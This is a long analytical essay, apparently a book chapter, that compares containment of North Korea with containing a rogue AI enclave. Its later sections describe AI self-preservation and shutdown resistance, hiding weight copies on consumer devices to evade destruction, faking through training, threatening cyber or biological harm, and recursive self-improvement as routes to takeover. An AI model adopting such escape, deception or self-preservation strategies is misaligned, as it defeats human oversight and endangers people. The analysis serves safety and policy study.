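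Much of the smuggling happens at sea. Ships switch off their tracking equipment, and the experts found that North Korea had converted cargo vessels to carry fuel. They also reported breaches of the oil limit every year from 2018. In 2024, official reports to the United Nations accounted for only about 60 per cent of the permitted amount. But the BBC and the Open Source Centre, a research group, found that North Korean tankers had called at one Russian terminal 43 times between March and October of that year. They estimated that the tankers had collected more than a million barrels, over twice the annual limit. Enforcement continues in places. *Cambodia seized three ships for carrying North Korean cargo, US says* (Jooheon Kim, 2026) describes seizures that the American government disclosed in December 2026.

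Workers abroad are another source of money. According to the *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team*, published by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO), between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans were still working abroad, nearly all of them in China and Russia. They earned between $450 million and $800 million in 2025, and their government took nearly all of it. These wide ranges suggest how little outsiders can see. The full study, MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), draws on information from member governments and on press reports, not all of which the team could verify. North Korea also gets money through cyber theft and remote computer work.

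### China and Russia as patrons

China and Russia are North Korea's patrons, meaning outside states that supply or protect a contained power. Both can veto Security Council resolutions, but they voted for all ten sanctions resolutions between 2006 and 2017. Later violations of the sanctions therefore don't mean that the two states always opposed them.

China matters more to North Korea's economy, and trade between the two fell sharply when China enforced the stricter rules. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le commerce entre la Chine et la Corée du Nord* (2026) puts that trade at about $4.36 billion in 2017, before it fell steeply in 2018 and again when North Korea closed its borders during the pandemic. Trade then recovered to about $2.73 billion in 2025 and reached $2.53 billion in the first ten months of 2026.

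Much of this trade is legal, since the sanctions still permit food and many consumer goods. The Straits Times' *Busy bridge traffic shows importance of Chinese trade to North Korea* describes queues of trucks on a border bridge that opened in October 2026 after standing idle for 12 years. Official exports to China are mainly wigs, false beards, eyelashes and minerals, which suggests the bans still restrict what North Korea can sell openly. But China shipped nearly $2 billion of goods to North Korea in those ten months and bought only about a quarter as much. North Korea must cover the difference somehow, and the Chinese customs figures leave out smuggled goods and workers' earnings. Joung Eun-lee, a researcher at a South Korean state institute, told Reuters that China accounts for 96 to 98 per cent of North Korea's external trade, but that large joint projects will remain difficult without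 sanctions relief.

China could probably do more economic damage to North Korea than all its other opponents together. It has stopped short of that, and the usual explanation is that it fears what a collapse would bring: refugees crossing its border, loose nuclear weapons, and perhaps American troops in the North. American officials have shared some of these worries. Records at the National Security Archive show them concerned that a "starving North Korea" might create a "dangerously chaotic situation". Opponents who fear what would follow a collapse have a reason to limit their pressure.

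Russia changed sides more abruptly. After invading Ukraine in 2022 it needed ammunition, and North Korea had large stocks. According to a member government cited in the MSMT's 2025 study, Russian ships carried as many as 9 million artillery and rocket rounds from North Korea in 2024. The Open Source Centre's estimate is much lower, at 4.2 to 5.8 million between August 2023 and March 2025, but both figures are very large for a country under an arms embargo. North Korea also sent at least 100 ballistic missiles in 2024, according to the same government, and deployed more than 11,000 troops late that year. Russia and North Korea publicly acknowledged the troops in April 2025.

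In return, according to the MSMT, Russia has supplied oil, air defence equipment and access to banking. It has also shared data on how North Korean missiles perform in combat, which has helped improve their guidance. These claims come from governments that oppose both countries, but Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation, independently examined missile wreckage in Ukraine and identified it as North Korean.

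Russia also weakened the monitoring. In March 2024 it vetoed the renewal of the expert panel, which had begun to investigate the arms shipments, and the panel's mandate ended on 30 April. The MSMT took over some of its work that October. But the *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) from Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council, notes that some Council members don't think the MSMT has the authority of a body the Council created.

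By the end of 2026, North Korea was less isolated than it had been in years. Xi Jinping visited in June, and Kim Jong Un made a state visit to Beijing in December. In October the European Union was still adding names to its sanctions list, including a shipping company it accused of carrying Russian petroleum to North Korea, according to RMF24's *UE przedstawiła kolejne sankcje. Poważne konsekwencje dla Rosji i Korei Północnej*. The sanctions had depended on Russia having nothing important to gain from North Korea. The war in Ukraine changed that, and Russia's new need was enough to undo a good deal of what other governments were still trying to enforce.

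### Conquest and capability

Containment appears to have prevented a second North Korean attempt to conquer the South, since none has occurred while the policy has been in force. By its own definition, the policy worked. But American governments had also promised to keep North Korea from acquiring nuclear weapons, and they failed to prevent it from building an arsenal.

These two results are connected, because the decades of truce gave North Korea time to build. In 1994, an American president considering a strike faced artillery aimed at Seoul and possibly enough plutonium for one or two bombs. A president considering one now would face the same artillery, about 60 warheads and missiles that may be able to reach American cities. South Korea grew enormously richer over the same period, so by most measures the containing side's position improved. But it worsened on the measure that mattered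 most for rollback, the number of people who would die in an attempt. An AI enclave could also become much harder to remove while staying inside its boundary.

That doesn't show that Clinton should have ordered the strike. It might have destroyed the reactor without starting a war, or it might have caused hundreds of thousands of casualties and left North Korea determined to rebuild in secret. Waiting avoided the risk of an immediate war, but if war ever comes, it will be worse. Waiting has also left some 26 million North Koreans under a government that, according to the UN human rights chief, severely restricts their access to food and healthcare and their freedom of movement and expression.

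Governments disagree about whether pressure slowed the weapons programme or encouraged it. The United States, Britain and France favour using sanctions to manage the threat, and some evidence supports their view. Chinese trade collapsed after 2017, and a country that has to smuggle foreign missile parts through middlemen will usually pay more and wait longer. The strictest measures came after most of the nuclear tests, so they couldn't have stopped the early work. The recent rise in warheads came as enforcement was weakening, which one would expect if earlier pressure had been holding the programme back.

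China and Russia instead blame the United States and its allies for raising tensions and say that Washington has offered too little to bring North Korea into talks. A related argument is that isolation made the bomb more attractive, because a government with few allies and little trade had less to lose from sanctions. North Korea could also see what happened to leaders without nuclear weapons. The United States overthrew Saddam Hussein in Iraq in 2003, and Muammar Gaddafi of Libya, who gave up his weapons programme that same year, fell in 2011 to rebels with NATO air support. In October 2026, after eleven countries and the European Union called for continued enforcement of sanctions, North Korea's foreign ministry said that sanctions would not affect the country's position as a nuclear state, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions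 as 'strategic failure'* (2026).

The timing fits neither account neatly. North Korea built the Yongbyon reactor in the 1980s, when it still had Soviet support and faced no UN sanctions, so isolation can't be the original cause. Isolation may have strengthened the motive after the Soviet Union collapsed. If it were still the main cause, one might expect the programme to slow as Chinese trade and Russian support returned, but in June 2026 South Korean authorities identified what they believe is another new uranium enrichment plant.

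The sanctions probably delayed North Korea's nuclear arsenal and kept it smaller than it would have been, though nobody can say by how much. They never came close to stopping it, because that would have required China to cut off a neighbour whose collapse it feared, and to keep doing so for decades.

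## Could a rogue AI be deterred?

If American protection has kept North Korea from invading the South again, it has done so by threat. The North's leaders know that an invasion would mean war with the United States and that they would probably lose everything. Such a threat leaves the adversary able to attack, so it works only if the adversary decides not to. For that, the adversary must know about the threat and which acts would trigger it, believe that the other side would carry it out, and care about what it would lose. It must also expect to be spared if it complies, because a government that expects an attack whatever it does gains nothing by holding back.

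Deterrence in Korea roughly met these requirements. American troops stood where an invasion would hit them, which made the threat easy to believe, and the North's rulers valued their power. Washington also left them alone for decades, though it came close to striking in 1994. Nobody has tried to deter a rogue AI, so the case for or against trying rests on reasoning about its goals and on tests of current models.

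### Would an AI respond to threats?

In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) doubt that a rogue AI could be deterred. Writing from Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, they accept that deterrence may still work between states. But deterrence requires an adversary that perceives threats, weighs costs and changes course to avoid punishment, and they think a highly capable, self-preserving AI outside human control is unlikely to have those incentives or make decisions that way. They argue that sanctions, legal liability and even military force may stop working once such an AI can copy itself, manipulate information and secure its own computing power or energy.

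The first part of this argument is hard to reconcile with the word "self-preserving". An AI that tries to preserve itself has something to lose, and the paper doesn't explain why it would ignore that risk. The point about copies and independent energy is stronger, because an AI that had both could survive whatever humans threatened to do. An AI in an enclave of four or five data centres at known addresses might not have both yet.

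The counterargument is that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to keep existing, which AI researchers call instrumental convergence. In the field's standard example, an AI that wants only to make paperclips needn't fear death, but it can expect fewer paperclips if someone destroys its machines. Goldstein uses this reasoning to explain why AIs would seek power and resist an off-switch, which is a reason to expect conflict. But the same reasoning suggests that humans could put pressure on an AI by threatening to destroy its machines. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) cites experiments in which AI systems resisted being shut down. Those experiments tested existing models, so they are weak evidence about a far more capable system.

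But such an AI would value survival only as a means to its goal. Soviet leaders, if Bohlen was right, wanted to keep their power for its own sake. An AI would give up its existence if that served its goal better, for instance if one last act would achieve the goal or if another system would keep pursuing it.

A capable AI with access to the news would easily learn of a threat, but it might expect to avoid punishment by acting in secret. Generous and colleagues point out that an aggressor holds back only if it thinks it might get caught. A state that launched a nuclear missile could not expect to stay anonymous, because satellites detect launches and investigators can analyse the debris. But an AI might use a cyberattack or a slow-acting biological weapon that nobody could trace, or fake evidence against someone else. Threats would work best against acts that are hard to hide, such as seizing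 another data centre.

Whether the AI believed a threat would depend partly on how much carrying it out would harm humans. The most drastic measure Gruetzemacher considers is shutting down electricity and other critical infrastructure, which he expects would disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. An AI could reasonably doubt that any government would do this. He argues that societies can make the threat more believable by preparing to survive a shutdown, with secure food and medical supplies, backup power and plans for governing through the disruption. Officials would then be more willing to give the order.

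This is close to NSC-68's argument that a country able to answer a small attack only with total war was bluffing. The logic is sound, but Gruetzemacher gives it only a few paragraphs and has no evidence about how an AI would judge such preparations. The argument also matters less for a small enclave, since bombing a few buildings would not require anyone to live without electricity for months.

The AI might know a lot about which threats were bluffs. Generous and colleagues warn that developers train AI systems on public discussions of how to counter those systems, and compare this to handing an adversary one's war plans. Moscow had to guess what secret reports such as NSC-68 contained, whereas an AI might have read every published argument about what governments were and were not willing to do.

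The requirement that the AI expect to be left alone looks hardest to meet. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) describes misaligned AIs, meaning AIs with goals their developers did not intend, as having "little to lose". If such an AI openly pursues its goal, its developers will modify it or shut it down, so even a rebellion that will probably fail may be its best option. An AI in an enclave would be in the same position if it believed humans were only waiting for an easier way to destroy it.

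Promising to spare the AI would help only if it believed the promise. Forethought suggests public commitments, legal bodies bound to honour them, a communication channel on which humans never make false offers, and a long record of keeping small promises. These ideas are meant for AIs that still work for humans, which have trouble trusting what they hear because humans control almost everything they see. A rogue AI in an enclave might be able to check more for itself, but it would also know that the people making the promise regarded it as an enemy.

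### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the requirements interact. Suppose an enclave holds 9 per cent of what total victory would bring. It can keep that share or try to take everything, and if it fails, it will have nothing.

If the AI is risk-neutral, meaning that it values resources in proportion to their amount, it gambles on getting 100 per cent rather than accepting a certain 9 per cent whenever it puts its chance of success above 9 per cent.

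Now suppose the AI values resources by their square root, so that each addition matters less than the one before. The square root of 0.09 is 0.3, so its present holdings already give it 30 per cent of the value of having everything. It gambles only if its chance of winning is above 30 per cent. Because this AI is risk-averse, the same threat deters it even when its chance of winning is more than three times as high as in the previous case.

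Hidden copies weaken the threat because they leave the AI with less to lose, even though it is as cautious as before. If copies elsewhere would keep 4 per cent after a defeat, losing is worth the square root of 0.04, or 0.2, instead of zero. With a chance of winning *p*, the gamble is worth *p* + 0.2(1 − *p*), which exceeds 0.3 once *p* is above 12.5 per cent.

Fear of an attack has a similar effect. Suppose there are no copies, but the AI thinks there is an even chance that humans will destroy it if it waits. Waiting is then worth half as much, so the square-root AI gambles when its chance of success is above 15 per cent.

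| How the AI values resources | Defeat leaves nothing | Copies keep 4% after defeat | No copies, but a 50% chance of attack if it waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to their amount | 9% | about 5% | 4.5% |
| By their square root | 30% | 12.5% | 15% |

*Chance of winning above which the AI gambles.*

The copies matter because of what the AI expects them to achieve later, even if they hold nothing on the day of the defeat. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that splits its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, among many consumer devices. A small program monitors the news until humans relax their emergency measures, then restarts the AI with what it learned from failing. He concedes that the AI would run very slowly, and it would first have to obtain passwords for many devices. But punishment would lose some of its force if the AI merely thought such a plan might work.

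Deterrence also depends on whether the AI cares about its copies. Forethought discusses a related question about payment: whether one running copy of an AI would value resources that went to another. If a copy cared only about its own holdings, the survival of other copies would not make up for its own destruction. Copies that all wanted the same result in the world would be largely interchangeable, so destroying one would be a small loss to the rest.

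All these thresholds apply to the AI's own estimate of its chances, which could be wrong. Goldstein uses a standard model that treats war as a lottery for the whole prize, in which fighting destroys part of the prize. If the two sides are evenly matched and war destroys 20 per cent, each can expect 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 per cent, so both would do better with any peaceful division that gives each of them more than that. But if each side believes it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, each expects 56 per cent from war, and no division can give both that much.

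Goldstein thinks misjudgements of this kind are especially likely between humans and AIs. Nobody knows how to convert a score on an AI test into a chance of winning a war, and there are no earlier wars between humans and AIs to learn from. The two sides might also analyse the same evidence differently. He expects some humans to be overconfident because they can't imagine an AI as anything but obedient. Each side would also have a reason to exaggerate its strength, and the other would find the claims hard to check. In the first version of the square-root example, an enclave that put its chance of winning at 35 per cent would attack, even if every human analyst put that chance at 5 per cent.

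### Could developers make AIs more cautious?

The example gives developers a reason to want risk-averse AIs, and Forethought proposes training AIs to be risk-averse as insurance in case their goals turn out wrong. Its model AI values a wealth of *w* dollars at 1 − e<sup>−0.01*w*</sup>. This value rises quickly, then levels off just below 1, so a few hundred dollars is worth almost as much to the AI as the whole universe. It would prefer a 51 per cent chance of receiving about $394 to a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe. A risk-neutral AI with the same chance of success would want more than half the universe to give up the attempt.

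An enclave with this attitude and a few data centres would already have nearly everything it wanted, and would gamble only if it were almost certain to win. But extreme caution has a drawback. Forethought notes that an AI even more risk-averse than the one in Forethought's model would rather steal $10 with near certainty than accept a 51 per cent chance of the $394. Similarly, an enclave might keep renting servers through a front company, one at a time, because each step was small and safe, and a threat of all-out war would do little to stop it.

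It is hard to say how close existing models come to this. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or none. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at about 7.6 tokens, and GPT-5.6 valued it at about 9.5, which the researchers count as risk-neutral. An AI that followed the square-root rule would have valued it at 5.

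The same researchers got different results with dollars. The gamble paid either half or one and a half times its average value, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up about 5 per cent of the average for certainty at the lowest stakes and about 15 per cent at the highest. GPT-5.6 went from zero to about 8 per cent. The square-root rule implies about 7 per cent at every level, so all three models were more cautious than the square-root AI at the highest stakes, although they had been much less cautious than it in the token test. The models don't seem to have a single attitude to risk that one could measure with a test and use in a calculation.

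In another version, Mikaelson and colleagues told the models that their tokens would decide how many extra processors they or another AI received. Several models became more cautious, but GPT-5.6 did not change its answers. Of the tests, this one comes closest to offering the resources an enclave would want. But all the gambles had even odds, and an enclave might be tempted by a small chance of an enormous prize. The researchers also warn that answers about lotteries may not predict what a model does when it acts on its own.

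Training can change these attitudes to some extent. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote first-person descriptions of an agent for which extra money and computing power quickly lose their value. They gave a description to one copy of a model and trained a second copy, which was not given the description, to answer as the first did. They tried this on two sizes each of Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. On the main test, the trained Gemma models matched the copies that were given the description, while the Qwen models improved much less.

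When Dhoot and colleagues changed the form of the questions, the best Qwen versions chose the intended option 90 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 per cent for models trained directly on the original format. The larger Gemma model, however, became too cautious on close decisions. All four models also became more likely to prefer immediate rewards. This could make an AI in an enclave easier or harder to deter, since an impatient AI would care less about a distant victory but also less about a punishment that might come years later.

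This work comes too late for a government already facing an enclave, because the training would have to happen before developers lost control. Its effects would also have to survive whatever went wrong. Forethought admits that an ambitious AI already hiding its goals would try to fake its way through the training. Nobody can safely train a model on real opportunities to take over the world, so caution learned from small bets would have to carry over to very large ones. Forethought reports that the caution carried over substantially but imperfectly in its first experiments.

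Caution could also work against peace. An AI that dislikes uncertainty may dislike living under a permanent threat and might see victory as the way to end it. Forethought considers a related worry about AIs in paid work and calculates that slightly higher pay would outweigh it. That answer seems less reassuring when the AI is in an enclave and expects an air strike (see the last column of the table).

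### Punishment and denial

The threats discussed so far are deterrence by punishment, which makes defeat worse, whereas deterrence by denial makes victory less likely. In the example with hidden copies, the square-root AI gambles if its chance of winning is above 12.5 per cent. Even if humans couldn't find the copies, they might improve their defences enough to cut that chance from 20 per cent to 10. The square-root AI would then do better not to gamble, but the risk-neutral AI would still gamble.

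Deterrence by denial depends less on the adversary's motives and beliefs. The AI doesn't have to value its survival, believe that anyone will retaliate or trust a promise to spare it. It does have to recognise that its chances of success are poor, but if it misjudges them and attacks anyway, the defences are still in place, whereas a threat of punishment has already failed.

Gruetzemacher recommends building defences on physical and mathematical limits that no intelligence can get round. Robots could be built to stop working unless a human-controlled station regularly sent them a coded authorisation, which their hardware would check so that software could not override it. Power plants could have a manual shutdown that no hacker could disable. Such measures would push an AI towards less certain methods, such as persuading people to help it. He presents these as examples that experts would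 need to refine, and warns that many might achieve little unless most of the world adopted them.

Denial requires humans to find and block every promising route, including routes that only the AI has thought of. Punishment doesn't, because a threat to bomb the AI's enclave if it takes another data centre applies whatever method it uses, provided that humans notice. The two also reinforce each other, since a moderate penalty is enough to deter an AI that has a poor chance of winning. American troops in South Korea serve both purposes, because they would help to stop an invasion and their deaths would bring the United States into a larger war.

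Denial is least reliable against an AI that thinks its time is running out. Gruetzemacher suggests that if humans closed the easiest paths to victory, an AI that knew it would soon be replaced might take large risks on the remaining ones.

The size of the punishment matters too. If humans threatened to destroy the whole enclave over any violation, the AI would have no reason to stop after the first one. Threatening to destroy one data centre at a time would leave the AI something to protect, but would also give it time to spread what was left.

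### When the enclave makes the threats

The enclave could also deter humans by threatening to harm them if they attacked it, as North Korea does with Seoul. Goldstein expects AIs with roughly human-level power to be capable of cyberattacks, drone attacks, and chemical and biological terrorism. He also notes that chemical and biological weapons may have no effect on machines. One reason for governments not to release a contagious disease is that it could infect their own people. An AI could not catch the disease, though it might lose the people who supplied its electricity and spare parts.

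The enclave's threats would have to meet the same requirements that make human threats difficult. It would have to tell humans what it could do, which might make the weapon useless. If it revealed a flaw in the software that runs a power grid, engineers could repair it. A hidden stock of some pathogen would be harder to remove. The enclave would be tempted to bluff, because a government told of malicious code in its water system might have no quick way to check. Goldstein expects bluffs to be more effective than usual when nobody can measure the AI's abilities well.

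Humans might doubt that the AI would carry out a threat that damaged its suppliers. They would have less reason to doubt it if they were about to destroy the enclave, since the AI would then have nothing left to protect. Hidden copies could also retaliate afterwards. Nuclear powers similarly keep missile submarines at sea so that an enemy can't prevent retaliation by striking first. Hidden copies would therefore make the AI's threats more believable, as well as making punishment less frightening to it.

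Humans might put up with the AI's threats for a long time, as they have with North Korea's, if it used them only to protect what its enclave already held and not to demand more. But they would need some confidence that it wouldn't expand if they left it alone. If they expected it to expand anyway, its threats would give them a reason to attack early, before it could do more damage.

The preparations that Gruetzemacher recommends would help here too. A country with enough stored food, medicine and backup power to get through a long blackout has less to fear from an AI that threatens to cause one. But the country could also attack the enclave at less risk to itself, and the AI might take the preparations as a sign that an attack was coming. American and Soviet leaders faced the same difficulty with missile defences. A country that could shoot down most of the missiles fired in retaliation might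 be tempted to strike first, and this was one reason the two governments agreed to limit such defences in 1972.

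## Would time favour the side doing the containing?

Kennan could recommend patience because he expected the Soviet system to weaken while the West waited. A rogue AI might use that time to improve itself. If it improved faster than everyone else's AI, each year of containment would leave humans weaker relative to it, and they would have a reason to attack while they could still win.

### Why a rising power can't promise peace

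Goldstein analyses this danger with the bargaining model that the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995, which he also applies to misjudged odds. The model treats war as a lottery over a prize worth 1. If humans win with probability *p* and the fighting destroys a share *d* of the prize, war is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to humans and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to the AI.

Suppose humans had a 95 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy 10 per cent of the prize. War would then be worth 85.5 per cent of the original prize to humans and 4.5 per cent to the AI, on average. Both would do better than war under any settlement that left the AI between 4.5 and 14.5 per cent. The imaginary enclave in the example about deterrence held 9 per cent, which falls inside that range.

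Disagreement about who would win can prevent such a settlement, and so can a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer a bargain to war but one cannot trust the other to keep it later. Goldstein, following the political scientist Robert Powell, points out that a commitment problem can cause war even when the two sides agree on every fact. If an AI accepted 9 per cent while it was weak and later became strong enough to win most of the prize, it could demand new terms, and no court could stop it. Humans would know this when deciding whether to sign.

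A two-period example, again with invented numbers, shows how much stronger the AI would have to become before this mattered. Each period has a prize worth 1. A war now would decide who gets both prizes and destroy 10 per cent of each. Humans would win with probability 0.95, so their expected gain from attacking is 2 × 0.95 × 0.9, or 1.71.

If humans wait instead, the most they can get in the first period is the whole prize, worth 1. In the second period the AI can fight if it dislikes its share, so it will accept no less than 0.9(1 − *p*), where *p* is the humans' chance of winning by then. Peace is therefore worth at most 2 − 0.9(1 − *p*) to humans, which is less than 1.71 when *p* is below about 0.68. In that case no offer the AI could make would be enough, because even if it gave up everything in the first period, it could not commit to accepting less in the second.

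The example assumes that humans care equally about both periods, that both sides know the odds, that a victory now would end the dispute for good, and that humans get the best settlement the AI would accept. The last assumption overstates the value of peace, because an enclave that conceded everything in the first period would no longer be an enclave. If the enclave kept its 9 per cent during that period, humans would do better to fight now once *p* fell below about 0.78.

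| Share of each prize that war destroys | AI concedes everything in the first period | AI keeps 9% in the first period |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| 30% | 0.04 | 0.17 |

*Humans' later chance of winning below which war now pays more than peace.*

Whether humans should attack depends heavily on how much damage a war would do. If it would destroy 30 per cent of what they value, they should tolerate an adversary that will almost certainly be able to beat them later, at least if it concedes everything until then. At 5 per cent, even a modest decline in their prospects justifies an attack. An AI confined to a few data centres with no hostages nearby would fall near the top of the table, where war does little damage, so it has a reason to acquire some means of doing harm as early as it can.

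The speed of a shift in power matters too. Goldstein cites Jack Levy, another political scientist, who argues that leaders treat a rapid shift as a sign of how far the rival will eventually pull ahead. A rapid shift also leaves them less time to find allies, build up their own strength or reach an accommodation. Levy's examples of sudden shifts that made war more likely include Russia's completion of the trans-Siberian railway in 1904 and the Iraqi nuclear programme. Goldstein expects AI to produce sudden shifts because larger training runs have sometimes given models abilities that smaller models lacked entirely, although he also expects steadier gains.

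Fearon later argued that when power shifts gradually, rational opponents may be able to keep renegotiating and avoid war. Containment could still fail, because humans could concede a little at each step and eventually lose most of what was in dispute, even if no single concession was worth fighting a war over.

Some concessions would make the AI stronger. Goldstein mentions the Golan Heights, the high ground that Israel captured from Syria in 1967. Whoever held it would have an advantage in the next war, so neither side could safely leave it to the other. He thinks an AI's right to improve itself would be just as hard to bargain over, because even a little self-improvement would give it a little more power. Humans could not safely offer it an extra data centre in exchange for peace either. An off-switch would be hard to agree on for the opposite reason, since accepting one would immediately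 make the AI weaker.

### A gap of a hundred to one

How far *p* falls depends on how fast each side improves. A rough measure is effective computing power, the amount of hardware multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. If new methods let developers train an equally capable model with a third of the computation, efficiency has tripled.

Suppose an enclave starts with a hundredth of the effective computing power outside and can't obtain more chips. Outside, the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency grows 3-fold, so effective computing power grows 7.5-fold. Even if the enclave's efficiency grew 6-fold a year, compared with 3-fold outside, it would fall further behind. The outside would have 125 times the enclave's effective computing power after one year and nearly 200 times after three.

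If its efficiency grew 60-fold a year, the enclave would gain on the outside by a factor of 8 each year and catch up in about 2.2 years (ln 100 / ln 8). By then, its efficiency would have grown about 8,700-fold. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that better methods cut the time needed to train a model to the standard of GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The enclave would need more than twelve times that improvement in less than a third of the time, with far less hardware for experiments.

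The outside growth rates are also assumptions. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the world's stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year and that efficiency is improving 3-fold to 10-fold a year. If efficiency improves 10-fold, the outside would grow 33-fold a year, and even the enclave growing 60-fold a year would need almost eight years to catch up.

Copying would help the enclave. If it could read and use everything that outside researchers published, it would get their 3-fold gain without doing the research itself. It would then need to contribute only a further 2.5-fold improvement a year to keep pace, provided its own discoveries added to theirs instead of duplicating them.

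Governments might well want to pause AI development after an AI had escaped, but a pause outside the enclave would help the rogue AI even more. If chips and efficiency outside both stopped improving, the enclave that improved 6-fold a year would catch up in about 2.6 years instead of falling further behind.

Humans might have to keep improving their own AI to contain somebody else's, which risks producing another rogue. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that people might be more likely to lose control of AI systems that could fully build their own successors. Waiting carried no equivalent risk in the Cold War, because West Germany's industrial growth did not threaten to create a second Soviet Union. A coalition that sped up its AI research could also alarm governments outside it. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that countries have an incentive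 to start a preventive war against a rival that seems about to gain a decisive advantage from AI. They think this is especially likely if the rival can't credibly promise not to use that advantage for domination.

Even if time favours humans, peace may not last, because the AI would then be the declining side. In the two-period example, attacking now is worth 2 × 0.05 × 0.9, or 0.09, to the AI. It gets the same by keeping its 9 per cent for one period, even if it expects nothing afterwards. A 10 per cent chance of winning would double the value of attacking, and the AI would then prefer war unless it trusted humans to leave it something later. Soviet leaders were less tempted to attack early because their doctrine was that communism would eventually prevail. An AI that could read forecasts of chip production might conclude that its own position would weaken.

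Equal computing power would not give the AI an even chance of winning a war, since humans would still have the armies, factories and land. But the AI might become dangerous long before it matched humans in computing power. The growth figures show which side is gaining, but nobody has a reliable way to convert them into a value of *p*.

### Is AI research speeding itself up?

Growth of 60-fold a year would almost certainly require recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that are in turn better at AI research. AI companies have begun to rely on AI for some of this work. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged roughly 8 times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. An OpenAI chart reproduced in Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily use of coding agents rising from close to $0 in February 2026 to about $600 in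 late August. But code and spending are inputs to research, and a company could increase both greatly without discovering better methods any faster.

Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists, ask when this feedback would become what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems could speed up AI progress without any growth in human labour, training hardware or other outside inputs. An enclave with fixed chips and no human staff would be in a very similar position.

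Their test multiplies three quantities: the effect of research effort on efficiency, the effect of AI capability on research effort, and the effect of efficiency on capability. Acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1. They put the first at about 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the third at about 6.5, measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests. The second would then have to be at least 0.15, meaning that one more point on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, two successive Anthropic models, differed by one point.

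They have not measured that second quantity directly, so they estimate it roughly. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was hard to distinguish from zero. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that their productivity had risen 4-fold. Over 16 points, that is a compound gain of about 9 per cent a point, well below 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated their gain, which would make the true figure even lower. They also think the gain per point has been rising.

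This comparison depends heavily on the first quantity. They use an estimate that efficiency triples each year, but they also cite one of 10-fold. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate. The error could just as easily be in the other direction. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort as a whole is growing much faster than 3-fold, each unit of effort is achieving less and the threshold is higher than 15 per cent. The result is better read as a sign that the threshold may be close than as evidence that AI research is safely below it. Two of the co-authors, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, write in a note published by METR (2026), the research organisation where they work on measuring AI abilities, that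 "we cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration".

### What a shortage of chips would do

Developers use computing for much more than the training run that produces a finished model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on final training runs and nearly all the rest on experiments. An enclave would have to divide a small stock of chips among experiments, training, running the copies that did the research, earning money and defending itself. More intelligent researchers might waste fewer experiments, but economists' attempts to measure how far research labour can replace experimental computing have been inconclusive.

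Better methods may also be useless without more hardware. Studies of past progress suggest that efficiency improved by about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest ones, so many of the advances helped mainly at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which efficiency *A* helps only until it matches training compute *T*, so that capability equals *T* multiplied by the smaller of *A* and *T*. In that case, an enclave with a fixed *T* would soon reach a capability limit of *T*<sup>2</sup>, however good its methods became.

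They also give a reason to doubt that this case applies. Developers may have found methods that suit large computers because they expected to have large computers. A system with a permanent shortage of chips would look for different methods, and nobody knows how many of those exist.

Progress could also be fast for a while and then stall. Suppose training has two stages that use equal amounts of computing, and an AI learns to do one of them with almost no computing. Training becomes only about twice as efficient, because the other stage still uses as much as before. Similarly, if software already runs at 50 per cent of its theoretical maximum speed, even a perfect programmer can only double that speed.

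An AI might also become much better at AI research without becoming much better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues expect the fastest gains in tasks where a computer can quickly check the answer, such as programming and mathematics. Running a war or a chip factory depends on slower feedback from the physical world. An enclave might therefore pull ahead in software without becoming much more likely to win a war, although its software skills would help it attack computer networks.

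*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models the same feedback with a number *R*, similar to the reproduction number of a disease. It equals *χa*/*σ*, where *a* is how much a gain in AI ability raises later research productivity, *χ* is the share of that effect that survives testing and training to reach the next system, and *σ* is the rate at which further progress gets harder. Each improvement leads to a larger one when *R* is above 1, and the effect fades when *R* is below 1.

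An enclave could raise *χ* by doing without human reviewers, and it might release new versions more often than a company would. But the time it takes to build each version limits how fast a lead can grow. In this model, a small lead grows by at most a factor of *R* in each development cycle, however much research is done. If *R* is 2 and a cycle takes six months, the lead can double at most twice a year. *R* also falls as the easy discoveries run out, until a new approach opens up more.

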